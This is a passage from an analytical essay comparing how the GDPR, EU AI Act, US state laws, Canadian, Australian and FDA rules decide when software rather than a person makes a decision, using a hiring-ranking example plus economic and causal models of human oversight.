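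The law covers only employees facing discipline or dismissal, so it does not help job applicants. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). He objected that the bill imposed notice duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The same objection could be made against any law with a low threshold.

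### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a different approach from the GDPR. It lists uses of AI that are normally high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the preamble, such a system does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision.

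To qualify for the exception, the system must be intended for one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task preparatory to an assessment

A provider of software that ranks applicants can't use the last item to claim the exception, even though ranking them prepares the recruiter's assessment in the ordinary sense of the word. Article 6(3) adds that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Software that predicts how well someone will do a job from data about her is profiling her, so it is high-risk whether the recruiter follows its ranking closely or ignores it, and nobody has to measure the ranking's influence.

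For systems that don't profile, the provider makes the assessment and must document it before putting the system on the market. It can assess only the intended use, since no employer has used the system yet. This avoids the difficulty in *SCHUFA*, where the status of a score depended on what each bank did with it. But the classification may be wrong for a particular employer. A tool that the provider intended only to check whether applications are complete could become decisive if a recruiter stops reading any application it marks as incomplete.

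Article 6 required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed that date, and the duties for high-risk recruitment systems had not begun to apply by late 2026. Once they do, providers will have to manage risks and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision taken "on the basis of the output" of such a system will be able to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is not limited to decisions based "solely" on the output, so an applicant could use it even if a recruiter considered and rejected them.

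### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and last amended in 2025, sets the lowest threshold of these rules. It binds federal departments and covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in administrative decisions. The assistance doesn't have to be substantial, so a department can't avoid the directive by arguing that its official would have reached the same result without the software.

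The directive adjusts the duties to the stakes instead. A department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels, and must publish the result. The duties, which include notice and an explanation, become stricter at higher levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive can therefore require human involvement, and that involvement doesn't exempt the department from the rules. An official could still underestimate the stakes on the questionnaire, but outsiders can read her answers.

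Australia sets a moderate threshold and imposes a light duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose certain uses of software in their privacy policies. The duty applies if an organisation has arranged for a computer program that uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" one. It must also be reasonable to expect that the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must distinguish the kinds of decision that software makes alone from those it contributes to.

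The Australian provision assumes that a program can make a decision, which the majority in *Pintarich* would have found hard to accept. It doesn't require an organisation to say anything about an individual case, so an applicant could learn from the policy that the employer uses software to rank candidates, but not that it had ranked her 700th.

### The hiring example under each law

The table assumes that the employer is a private company large enough to be covered, hires in the place where each law applies, and keeps its cut-off at 50. It also assumes that each law's duties are already in force.

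| Law | The 950 below the cut-off | The 50 on the shortlist | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered | Unclear | The employer screens out the 950 by rank alone. For the 50, it matters whether rank has more weight than any other criterion or overrules the recruiter. |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Covered | Unclear, probably covered | The ranking constrains whom the recruiter sees. For the 50, the employer might show that she reached her view independently, and the rules are not final. |
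| California, privacy regulations | Probably covered | Not covered if the recruiter's review is real | Nobody reviewed the 950. A recruiter who understands the ranking, considers all relevant information and can depart from it counts as human involvement. |
| California, SB 947 | Not covered | Not covered | The law concerns discipline and dismissal. |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Covered | Covered | The software profiles applicants, so the exception for systems without material influence is unavailable. |
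| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Not covered | Not covered | The directive binds federal departments. Its definition of the technology would otherwise fit, since the ranking assists human judgment. |
| Australia, Privacy Act | Covered | Probably covered | The ranking excludes the 950 and is closely connected with the choice among the 50, but the employer need only describe its practice in a privacy policy. |

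The 950 applicants are the easier group under any law that covers private hiring. Tests based on influence and tests based on human involvement give the same result for them, because the ranking had all the influence and no person was involved. The tests give different results for the applicant in 30th place. If the recruiter read his application properly, California's regulations don't cover him, but the AI Act still covers the ranking and Colorado's act may too.

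### The medical test

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. Among other conditions, the software must enable a health professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not "rely primarily" on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

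A program that recommends a drug may qualify for the exclusion if it displays the patient's test results, the relevant clinical guideline and the reason the guideline applies, because a doctor can check each of these and disagree. A program that produces an unexplained risk score doesn't give the doctor that opportunity. The FDA's guidance also treats software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. Under a separate condition, software that analyses medical images is a device even if it displays the reasons for its output.

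The test has an advantage over the employment laws because the FDA can apply it without knowing how often doctors follow the recommendation or how much weight they give it. The agency can examine the software, its labelling and its intended use before anyone relies on it. The test also gives the maker a reason to explain the recommendations, since a clear explanation can keep the software from being regulated as a device. An employer in New York can escape regulation by making its tool look less important, which doesn't help applicants.

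A doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation may still accept it without opening the explanation if she has four minutes per patient and the program is usually right. The exclusion would still apply, because it depends on what the software enables and what its maker intends. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance, saying it would generally not enforce device requirements against otherwise qualifying software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. A doctor then has no alternatives on the screen to compare, so she depends more on the explanation to judge the recommendation.

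The idea would transfer only partly to hiring. A recruiter could use an explanation of each rank to check the 50 applications in front of her, but no one would read the explanations for the other 950.

### The cost of a wider test

An influence test can cover workflows that Article 22 misses. A lender's well-trained staff may read every file and still give a great deal of weight to a score. The more careful their review, the less likely a test of human involvement is to cover the lender. But a borrower they refuse may still be entitled under Colorado's act to learn what the score contributed to the decision and to have the data behind the score corrected.

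Many of these laws give affected people less than Article 22 does, so people gain less from them than the laws' reach would suggest. Australia requires a statement in a privacy policy, and New York requires an audit and a notice. Of the laws that cover private hiring and use an influence test, only Colorado's gives a rejected applicant a chance of human reconsideration, and only where that is commercially reasonable.

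"Substantial" and "material" describe quantities without specifying how to measure them. A legislature can supply a formula, as New York's regulator did, but employers can then arrange their criteria to stay just below its threshold. If the legislature leaves the standard open, neither employers nor applicants know whether the law applies until a court or regulator decides. Methods for estimating influence exist, but they usually require records that only the deployer has.

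Laws can avoid much of the measuring. Canada covers any technology that assists a decision, and the AI Act covers every listed system that profiles people. These rules will sometimes burden an organisation whose staff hardly look at the software's output. That seems tolerable when the duty takes little effort, such as telling applicants that a ranking exists, but harder to justify when the duty is a full human review of every rejection. Newsom's complaint about innocuous tools is a good argument for making the lightest duties very light, but a weaker one for letting the employer decide in private which of its tools are innocuous.

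A threshold may be unavoidable for the more expensive duties. If so, a presumption like the one in Colorado's drafts has the best chance of working, provided that the employer must produce evidence to rebut it. An employer that forms its own view of each applicant can record that view before consulting the software. An employer without such a record would have to treat its software as influential, and would have no reason to redefine its criteria so that the score ranked second.

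## Who decides when software chooses what the person sees?

The recruiter and the manager in the hiring example make real choices, but only about the 50 applicants the software shows them.

The employer can accurately say that a person approved every hire, which makes the process sound fully human. It can also accurately say that people considered only 45 of the 995 rejected applicants, or 4.5%. The second description fits Article 22 better, because the article gives a right to each individual "data subject". If the recruiter and the manager did more than follow the ranking, people decided about the 45, while software alone determined the outcome for the other 950.

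In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale use the term "selective automation" for a process that has adequate human input in general but none in some people's cases. Davis and Schwemer quote their statement that human intervention can be "stratified by stages or by particular decision outcomes".

Some public authorities deliberately let software approve applications but not refuse them. Palmiotto describes the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa. Software checks each application against databases, a watchlist and risk profiles, and issues the authorisation if it finds no match. If it finds one, officials in a member state decide. Norway does much the same with some residence and citizenship applications. A person therefore considers everyone who might be refused, whereas in the hiring example people consider only those who might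 succeed. The hiring approach offers less protection against the software's mistakes but saves far more work. At three minutes each, reading the other 950 applications would take 47.5 hours.

### One recruitment tool, three processes

The number of people no human considers depends less on the software than on where an organisation puts it. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a municipality that was considering a commercial AI recruitment tool but hadn't yet installed it. They held more than ten hours of one-to-one interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider's representatives. They also read the municipality's policies and the provider's compliance documents, and checked their maps of the recruitment process with the people involved.

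The municipality's existing process for senior posts has eight steps. Candidates submit a CV, which a recruiter and the hiring manager score separately on a four-grade scale. They then meet to agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates take a personality test and attend an interview, the recruiter checks references, and the hiring manager makes the final choice.

The tool begins by filtering out candidates who don't meet mandatory requirements. It interviews the others by chat, scores their answers and ranks them, without using their CVs. Brännström and colleagues worked out three ways of fitting it into the process:

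| Integration | What the tool replaces | What people still do before the interviews | Whom the ranking excludes with no human selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Submission of the application | Score every candidate who meets the mandatory requirements, then agree a shortlist | Nobody |
| Assessment | Submission and the two separate human scorings | Agree a shortlist, with the tool's ranking and scores in front of them | Nobody, though the ranking may shape the shortlist |
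| Full | Submission, both scorings and the shortlisting meeting | Nothing | Everyone below a threshold |

To find out who decided to exclude a group of candidates, the researchers trace the process back from the exclusion, looking for human steps. Under full integration, they find only steps taken by the tool. People exercise judgment in the later interviews and the final choice, but only about candidates above the threshold. The hiring manager is formally accountable for the result, yet the researchers conclude that she would have no basis for taking responsibility for the rejection of candidates below the threshold.

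Assessment integration is harder to classify. The recruiter and the manager still discuss every candidate at the meeting, but they arrive without having scored anyone themselves. They can accept the tool's ranking without effort, while departing from it requires going through a candidate's detailed scores. The researchers expect this to make automation bias more likely. They infer this from the design, because nobody had yet held such a meeting with the tool.

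The categories are also slightly less distinct than they look. The tool applies the mandatory requirements in all three versions, so even under minimal integration some candidates have no human assessor. Whether software decided against them depends on whether applying a fixed rule counts as deciding. The provider also sends a minority of candidates' answers to human evaluators, and the recruiter can't tell their scores from automated ones. The researchers describe candidates below the threshold under full integration as unseen by any human assessor, but an evaluator may have read some of their answers. This probably doesn't make those rejections human decisions, because the evaluator only supplies a score and the threshold determines who is rejected. But it does mean that the municipality couldn't say which candidates the software had assessed alone.

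The hiring example corresponds to full integration. To move to the assessment version, the employer would have to give the people at the shortlisting meeting all 1,000 applications and enough time to do more than read down the ranking.

### What the ICO found among employers

A process can be described as assessment integration but work as full integration. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the ICO, the British regulator, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers and concludes that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, though most of them had described their tools as decision support.

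According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the report, the regulator contacted 37 employers during 2025, meeting 16 by video and corresponding with 21. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the regulator reviewed documents such as privacy notices and risk assessments. It judged that 16 employers were likely to be making solely automated decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

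In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button herself. It contrasts her with a recruiter whose involvement it considers meaningful. The recruiter's software also ranks people, but she goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can also consult the CVs.

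The ICO concludes that people in the same application process could be treated differently, and that employers must apply human involvement consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. The ICO lets employers choose instead to accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

The finding is good evidence that employers misjudge their own processes, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The ICO picked employers it thought likely to use such tools, partly from case studies on providers' websites, and taking part was voluntary. The ICO also describes the report as the product of engagement, not an audit. In many cases it inferred what managers did from evidence that they were "unlikely" to review low scorers. The report also cites supporting evidence from a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company,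 in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That figure needs some caution because Zinc sells services to recruiters.

### Possible and realised effects

Selective automation also complicates the requirement of a significant effect, because the ranking harmed the applicant in 700th place but helped the one in 30th.

Binns and Veale argue, as Palmiotto reports, that Article 22 of the GDPR covers effects "regardless of their valence", meaning good ones as well as bad ones. They infer this from a comparison with the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police use of personal data in the EU. The directive's similar rule on automated decisions refers to "adverse" legal effects, and the GDPR leaves that word out. If they are right, Norway's automatic grants of citizenship come under Article 22, and getting onto a shortlist could be a significant effect too.

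This still leaves cases in which the ranking could have excluded someone but didn't. Suppose only 40 people apply and the employer's cut-off remains at 50. The software ranks them as usual, and the recruiter reads all 40 applications without looking at the ranks. The ranking's actual effect was negligible, so it is as significant as it was with 1,000 applicants only if possible effects count too.

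The European guidelines seem to count possible effects, since their test is whether a decision has "the potential to significantly affect" someone's circumstances. But the phrase may only mean that a regulator needn't wait for harm to occur. The court's finding of a significant effect, described in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, doesn't resolve the question, because it concerned people the software had flagged, not those it had cleared.

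A sensible compromise would use each reading for a different purpose. The employer has to find a lawful ground and inform applicants before it knows the results, so these duties should depend on what the ranking could do to an applicant. The right to demand a review could depend on what the ranking actually did, since someone who got the job has little reason to want one. Article 22 doesn't draw this distinction, though, and makes all the safeguards depend on one concept of significance.

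### Options that never reach the chooser

An employer could end selective automation, but not *foreclosure*, by having a person consider every applicant. Foreclosure happens when an earlier step removes an outcome or a person, so that no human can choose them later. Suppose a bank offers ten loans and its software shows an adviser three for each customer. The adviser reads every file carefully and picks the best of the three. If the cheapest loan suits a customer but isn't among those three, he won't get it, even though nobody considered refusing it to him.

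In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a simple model of the power to propose options. In their model, an official proposes a public budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that everyone knows in advance.

Suppose one person chooses, her ideal budget is 50, and the fallback is 20. She dislikes a budget more the further it is from 50. The fallback is 30 away from her ideal, so she will accept anything from 20 to 80. (At 20 or 80 she is indifferent, and by assumption she accepts.) An official who wants 90 knows she would refuse it, so the official proposes 80. More generally, if her ideal is *c* and the fallback is a lower number *q*, she accepts anything from *q* to 2*c* − *q*.

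The outcome is 30 away from what she wanted but only 10 away from what the official wanted. Yet she understood the proposal, had full authority to reject it and could take as long as she liked. A regulator checking the quality of her review would find nothing wrong.

The official's power depends on how bad the fallback is for her. If it were 40, she would accept nothing above 60. If it were 5, she would accept anything up to 95, and the official could propose the 90 he wanted. In hiring, the fallback is usually to leave the post empty or advertise again. A manager who needs five people by Monday will choose from a shortlist she would have sent back in a quieter month.

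Software has no wishes, so the official's counterpart is whoever set the software's objective. A provider might train a ranking tool to predict how long people will stay in a job, while the manager mainly wants skilled people. The shortlist would then favour the provider's objective without anyone intending to manipulate her. But an ordinary ranking tool doesn't calculate how far it can shift a particular manager's choice, as the official in the model does. The 80 is therefore better read as the furthest a proposer could move a free and well-informed chooser than as a prediction about recruitment software. A system that its provider tuned on records of which proposals staff accept would be closer to the model.

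Adding options helps the chooser only if one of them is better for her than what she already had. If the official has offered a budget of 80 and must add a second, adding 40 helps her, because she takes it and ends up only 10 from her ideal. If he adds 85, she still takes 80. Similarly, a shortlist of many similar candidates can give a manager less choice than a shortlist of five people with different strengths.

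It also matters whether she can look for other options herself. Suppose she could propose a budget of 50, but the effort would be as bad for her as a budget 10 away from her ideal. Refusing the official's proposal would then be as bad as being 10 away, rather than 30, so she would accept only budgets from 40 to 60. As long as the official knew that she could and would make the effort, he would propose 60, and she wouldn't have to make it.

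A recruiter is usually in a weaker position than the chooser in the model, who knows exactly what she is missing. The recruiter can ask for another 50 names, but the same software supplies them from the same ranking, and she has no way of knowing that the person she would have liked best is in 700th place.

### Is every filter a decision?

Organisations constantly narrow the field before anyone chooses. An employer picks a website for its job advertisement, sets a closing date and asks for a degree, and these steps probably exclude more people than its managers do. If excluding someone were enough to make a decision about them, almost everything the employer did would count as such a decision.

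Data protection law doesn't cover many of these cases, because it applies only to the processing of personal data. An employer that advertises in one newspaper has processed no data about the readers of another. Online advertising is less clear, since software may use people's data to choose who sees the advertisement. Davis and Schwemer note that the European guidelines regard most targeted advertising as too trivial for Article 22. The case for applying it is stronger for a job advertisement than for a shoe advertisement, because someone who never learns of the job can't apply.

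The ICO's exclusion of fixed rules also covers some recruitment filters. Employers often begin with yes-or-no questions that recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. In *Key findings*, the ICO concludes that filtering on these answers isn't a decision. This is hard to reconcile with its older recruitment guidance, where one example of the risks of solely or partly automated decision-making was software that "incorrectly decides" that someone has no right to work.

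The two statements are compatible if the software in the older example works out the applicant's status from her documents, because it then makes a finding about her that may be wrong. When she answers a yes-or-no question, she supplies the finding herself and can usually predict the result. This seems a better reason for treating kill questions leniently than the fact that the rule is fixed. It also applies to fewer kill questions, because applicants must judge for themselves whether they have "the necessary skills", and two equally skilled applicants may answer differently.

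An employer could also filter applications without evaluating them, by reading the first 50 to arrive and ignoring the other 950. As with the ranking, those 950 people lose their chance without any person considering them. But here no software has assessed them either, so they could contest only when their applications arrived. If arrival time is unrelated to merit, the 50 will include on average only 2.5 of the 50 applicants the manager would have liked best. Her choice is poorer, but unlike a ranking with the wrong objective, the filter doesn't steer it towards any particular kind of applicant.

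Another possible limit is whether a human can still retrieve the excluded person later, but this matters only if the human has a reason and enough time to do so. The manager in the ICO's case study could open every red candidate's answers, and the ICO still found that she had rubber-stamped their rejections. If the possibility of retrieval were enough, a ranking would only postpone the case of the applicant in 700th place, as long as the recruiter could scroll down and invite her to an interview. That test would suit employers very well, because most software keeps the low-ranked applications somewhere.

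The test would be better if it asked whether anyone actually retrieves people. Suppose the recruiter reads 50 of the 950 low-ranked applications, chosen at random, and moves up anyone the software has misjudged. This would be a useful check on the ranking, but only those 50 applicants would have had human consideration. For the other 900, retrieval works better as a remedy than as a reason to say that no decision has occurred. An applicant would benefit from being able to ask the employer to retrieve her application, provided she learned about the ranking before the manager filled all five posts.

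Treating the simplest filters as automated decisions would burden British employers less than the objection assumes. An employer that treated its kill questions this way would usually only have to provide the safeguards, and reviewing a complaint takes little effort when someone has ticked the wrong box. The objection carries more weight in the EU, where the employer would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22. By excluding kill questions, the ICO saves British employers little work, and an applicant who ticked the wrong box loses a specific right to have a person correct the result.

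## Can cause and effect show who decided?

To find out whether something caused an outcome, we can ask what would have happened without it. When software recommends and a person chooses, we can ask whether the outcome would have taken effect if the person had done nothing, and whether it would have been the same if she had never seen the recommendation. These are questions of fact, but the answers may not show who decided.

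### Approval and veto

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing. They want to define precisely "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which engineers and lawyers use for quite different arrangements.

Baum and Laux call a person *constitutive* of a process if the process can't effectively produce any output without her contribution. They call her *corrective* if the process produces outputs by default (when nobody outside it intervenes), but she can prevent, change or override them. They compare a constitutive person to a gate and a corrective person to a switch.

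A person's role is constitutive if nothing happens without her approval, and corrective if the software's choice takes effect unless she vetoes it. Suppose software prepares 950 rejection emails on Friday evening, and the recruiter falls ill over the weekend. If she has to release the emails, no applicant hears anything on Monday. If they go out at noon on Monday unless she stops them, all 950 applicants receive one. An influential scale of automation, published in 2000, places these two arrangements at levels 5 and 6. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats a change in the kind of role the person has as another small increase in the machine's authority. The change matters most when the reviewer is absent or overloaded. If she reads every email before noon, both arrangements can lead to the same outcomes.

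Corrective involvement can also be *synchronous* or *asynchronous*. In synchronous involvement, the person can act before an output takes effect. In asynchronous involvement, she reviews what the system has already done and can only change how it treats later cases. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who periodically go through records of students' chats with an AI system and comment on its answers. Their comments may improve future answers but don't change those the students have already received. A weekly review counts as synchronous if the outputs don't take effect until it is done. The British regulator's draft guidance makes the same distinction, requiring the human to be involved before the organisation applies the decision to anyone.

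A person in a corrective role becomes necessary for an outcome when she intervenes to change it. If the recruiter stops one rejection email and invites the applicant in 700th place to an interview, the invitation depends on her, but the other 949 rejections don't. Article 22 gives its right to individuals, so it makes more sense to ask about each applicant's outcome than about the whole process.

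However, Baum and Laux warn that the classification depends on how we divide up the process. Their example is a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route, which she can override. Her role is constitutive for lane changes and corrective for the route. In an emergency, the car brakes before she can react, although she may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance.

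The hiring example has the same problem. If the process is "filling five posts", the manager is constitutive, because nobody gets a job until she chooses. If it is "rejecting applicants below the cut-off", she plays no part in it, and the recruiter is corrective at most. Both descriptions are accurate. Baum and Laux use "decision" for whatever a process produces, and they say their analysis doesn't settle whether a ranking is legally a decision. We have to choose a process before we can use their definitions to locate the decision, and much of the disagreement between the parties to a dispute is about that choice.

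Under these definitions, an employer that claims a person approves every decision must at least say which process it means. A sensible choice is to start from what happened to the affected person and ask whether anyone had to act before it took effect. When the emails go out by default, the applicant in 700th place is eliminated without anyone having to act.

### Approving an AI agent's plan

The division of the process matters even more with AI agents, which are software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal someone has set. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes four levels of human involvement. The user may approve every action, approve only significant ones while remaining free to step in at any time, approve only critical ones such as a large payment,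 or only observe. At the first level, she is constitutive for every action. At the second and third, she is constitutive for the actions that need her approval and at most corrective for the rest.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to draw up a shortlist. The agent proposes to score all 1,000 applications against the job advertisement, invite the top 50 applicants to interview and reject the rest. She approves the plan, and the agent spends two days carrying it out without asking her anything else. Did she take part in rejecting the applicant ranked 700th?

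The manager's approval on Monday was necessary for the rejection if the process is the whole two-day run, but not if the process is that one rejection. Over the whole run, she was constitutive, because the agent would have done nothing without her approval, so every rejection depended on her. If the process is one rejection, beginning when the agent opens the application, the agent produces the outcome by default. The manager is then corrective if she is watching and can stop it. If she has gone home, she is at most what Baum and Laux call *anticipatory*, meaning that she set limits in advance and can revise them for later runs. On their account, setting limits in advance doesn't make someone necessary for an individual outcome.

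A more useful question is how much the plan left open, as with Kalev and Vranjanin's argument that software may only execute a human decision. Someone who approves a plan to reject everyone without a driving licence has largely settled those cases, but approving a plan to reject the weaker candidates leaves open who they are.

An agent may also do something its user never approved. IMDA warns that an agent can misinterpret what the user wants or drift from an earlier plan. The agent might be unable to open some attachments and treat those applicants as unqualified. Their rejections would still depend on the manager's approval on Monday, but they would also depend on the employer having bought the software. That kind of dependence is too weak to make someone the decision-maker.

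IMDA recommends that organisations require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The obvious checkpoint here is just before the agent sends the 950 rejections, when the manager could still see whom it was about to reject and why. In *Tech futures*, an early report on AI agents, the ICO expects agents to increase automated decision-making and finds that a system's design affects how data protection law applies to it. Where the designer puts the approval step is one example.

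### Formal and real authority

A checkpoint still guarantees only that someone signs off. Baum and Laux accept that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine". Because no refusal takes effect without a signature, a clerk who signs 200 refusals in a morning without opening a file is just as constitutive as one who studies each file for an hour. They acknowledge this limit of the classification. They think rubber-stamping provides no meaningful oversight, and that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better than someone who has to sign everything.

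Economists have terms for the difference between the two clerks. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A superior who can overrule her subordinate may have little real authority if he knows much more than she does.

In the model, the superior and the subordinate consider several projects that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick at random. The superior has probability *E* of learning what all the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts it because she expects it to be better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do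 nothing.

The superior is uninformed with probability 1 − *E*, so the probability that the subordinate's proposal prevails because the superior is uninformed is (1 − *E*)*e*. Aghion and Tirole say that the subordinate has real authority in those cases.

We can treat the superior as a reviewer and the subordinate as a tool. *E* is then the chance that the reviewer learns enough about a file to form her own view, and *e* is the chance that the tool produces useful information about it. Suppose the reviewer has time to understand only 20% of her files, and the tool produces useful information about 90% of them. The tool has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If she gets enough time to understand 60% of the files, its share falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, even though her right to overrule it hasn't changed.

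A reviewer may also have a good reason to defer. In the model, an uninformed superior would do worse by overruling her subordinate at random, so a reviewer with too many files may be doing her best when she approves everything. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both increase the subordinate's real authority, and an employer controls both more than its recruiter does.

The comparison is imperfect because a subordinate in the model who has learned nothing admits it and proposes nothing, while ranking software usually ranks everyone. A reviewer who understands 20% of the files and follows the tool on the rest will follow it in 80% of cases, including 8% in which it had no useful information. This makes accepting a recommendation without understanding it less clearly sensible. As with Romer and Rosenthal's model, the comparison also has to treat the objective the provider built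 into the software as the proposer's interests.

It is hard to judge a tool's real authority by how often people overrule it. Suppose one reviewer understands every file and disagrees with 2% of the tool's proposals. Another understands only 4% of the files and disagrees with half of the tool's proposals for those files. Both overrule the tool in 2% of cases, but the first reviewer controls every outcome, while the second leaves 96% of them to the tool. Aghion and Tirole add that anyone who counts overrulings must correct for self-censorship, since a subordinate may not propose what he expects his superior to reject. Software can produce a similar pattern if its provider trains it on recommendations that reviewers accepted. A low override rate could then partly reflect the reviewers' influence on the tool.

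*E* may depend on how good the tool is. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an employee who works with an AI system. They find that she puts in less effort as the system improves, even when she has the final say. Suppose she values the system's choice half as much as her own favourite, and her effort has the simple cost they use as an illustration. If the system finds the best option 60% of the time, she becomes informed 70% of the time. If it improves to 90%, she becomes informed only 55% of the time. These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not evidence about real employees, but they give an employer reason to expect a review that worked with a mediocre tool to weaken with a good one.

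The model also helps explain why a right to stop something is often weaker than a right to approve it. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can reverse a project only after it has started, and only at a cost. Suppose reversal costs her 5, and the better project would gain her 2 in some cases and 10 in others. If the subordinate needed her approval beforehand, she would choose the better project every time. Once his project is under way, she steps in only when she would gain 10. A recruiter who finds a good applicant among people the software has already rejected is in a similar position, because bringing the applicant back may mean cancelling someone else's interview.

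### Measuring what the recommendation changed

So far we have asked what would happen without the person. We can instead keep the person and remove the recommendation. For a given file, D(1) is the outcome when she sees the recommendation, and D(0) is the outcome when she doesn't. The *influence* of the recommendation is the probability that D(1) differs from D(0).

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation for judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, who choose between requiring cash bail and releasing someone without a deposit. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) calls the notation's two outcomes "potential decisions" and argues that designers too often judge a tool by its predictions, as if organisations carried out its recommendations directly.

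Nobody can observe both D(1) and D(0) for the same case, because the judge either sees the recommendation or doesn't. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore used an experiment in which the judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases. The software had produced recommendations for the other cases too, so they could compare how often the judge's choice matched the recommendation in each group.

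Such a trial shows how often people match the tool with and without seeing it, but not which outcomes changed. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website where half the users shown the old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have affected everyone, by putting off all the users who would have clicked and attracting all those who wouldn't. More data of the same kind can't show which happened, but it does limit how many people the change could have affected.

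Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 files and can only grant or refuse each one. Staff in each office see a tool's recommendation and follow it in 980 files. Without seeing it, they would reach the same outcome as the tool in 970 files at the first office but only 700 at the second.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Files in which staff depart from the tool when they see its recommendation | 20 | 20 |
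| Files in which they would depart from it without seeing the recommendation | 30 | 300 |
| Fewest outcomes the recommendation can have changed | 10 | 280 |
| Most outcomes the recommendation can have changed | 50 | 320 |

When only two outcomes are possible, the recommendation changed a file's outcome exactly when staff would depart from the tool either with the recommendation or without it, but not both. In the first office, staff departed from the tool in 20 files after seeing the recommendation and would have departed in 30 without seeing it. If all 20 files are among the 30, the recommendation changed only 10 outcomes. If the two groups share no files, it changed 50. If they share *k* files, it changed 20 + 30 − 2*k* outcomes, where *k* can be anything from 0 to 20.

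In the second office, the same calculation gives 20 + 300 − 2*k*, which lies between 280 and 320. Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but the tool changed at most 5% of outcomes in the first and at least 28% in the second. Wagner's test, under which a reviewer who almost never disagrees probably has too little agency, would give the same result for both offices.

The upper limits include files in which seeing the recommendation led staff away from it, perhaps because they distrusted the tool and looked again. Kallus's bounds for changes in one direction imply that each office had between 0 and 20 such files. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits the basic version of those bounds to a 2004 paper by Gadbury and colleagues. If seeing the recommendation never leads staff away from it, the lower limits of 10 and 280 are exact. Even if it sometimes does, the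 true numbers are probably nearer those limits, because a difficult file is likely to make staff choose differently from the tool whether or not they see its recommendation.

Kallus shows that information about the files can narrow the range. Suppose that in the first office, all 30 departures without the recommendation would be in routine files, and all 20 departures with it are in complicated ones. The two groups can't overlap, so the recommendation changed exactly 50 outcomes.

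This kind of comparison would have helped determine how strongly a lender draws on a score, the question that *SCHUFA* left open. It would show roughly how many of the lender's refusals depended on the score, which the refusal rate alone can't show.

### What to compare with what

The measurement depends on what we hide and for how long. A recruiter who has used a ranking tool for two years may have learned to look for the qualities that earn a high rank. If so, when the employer hides the ranks for a week, she will still mostly choose candidates the tool ranks highly, and D(0) will be close to D(1). The trial would correctly measure the effect of seeing today's recommendation but miss most of the tool's effect on her judgment. Baum and Laux similarly describe a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to depend on an early-warning system's predictions, even when she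 overrides it.

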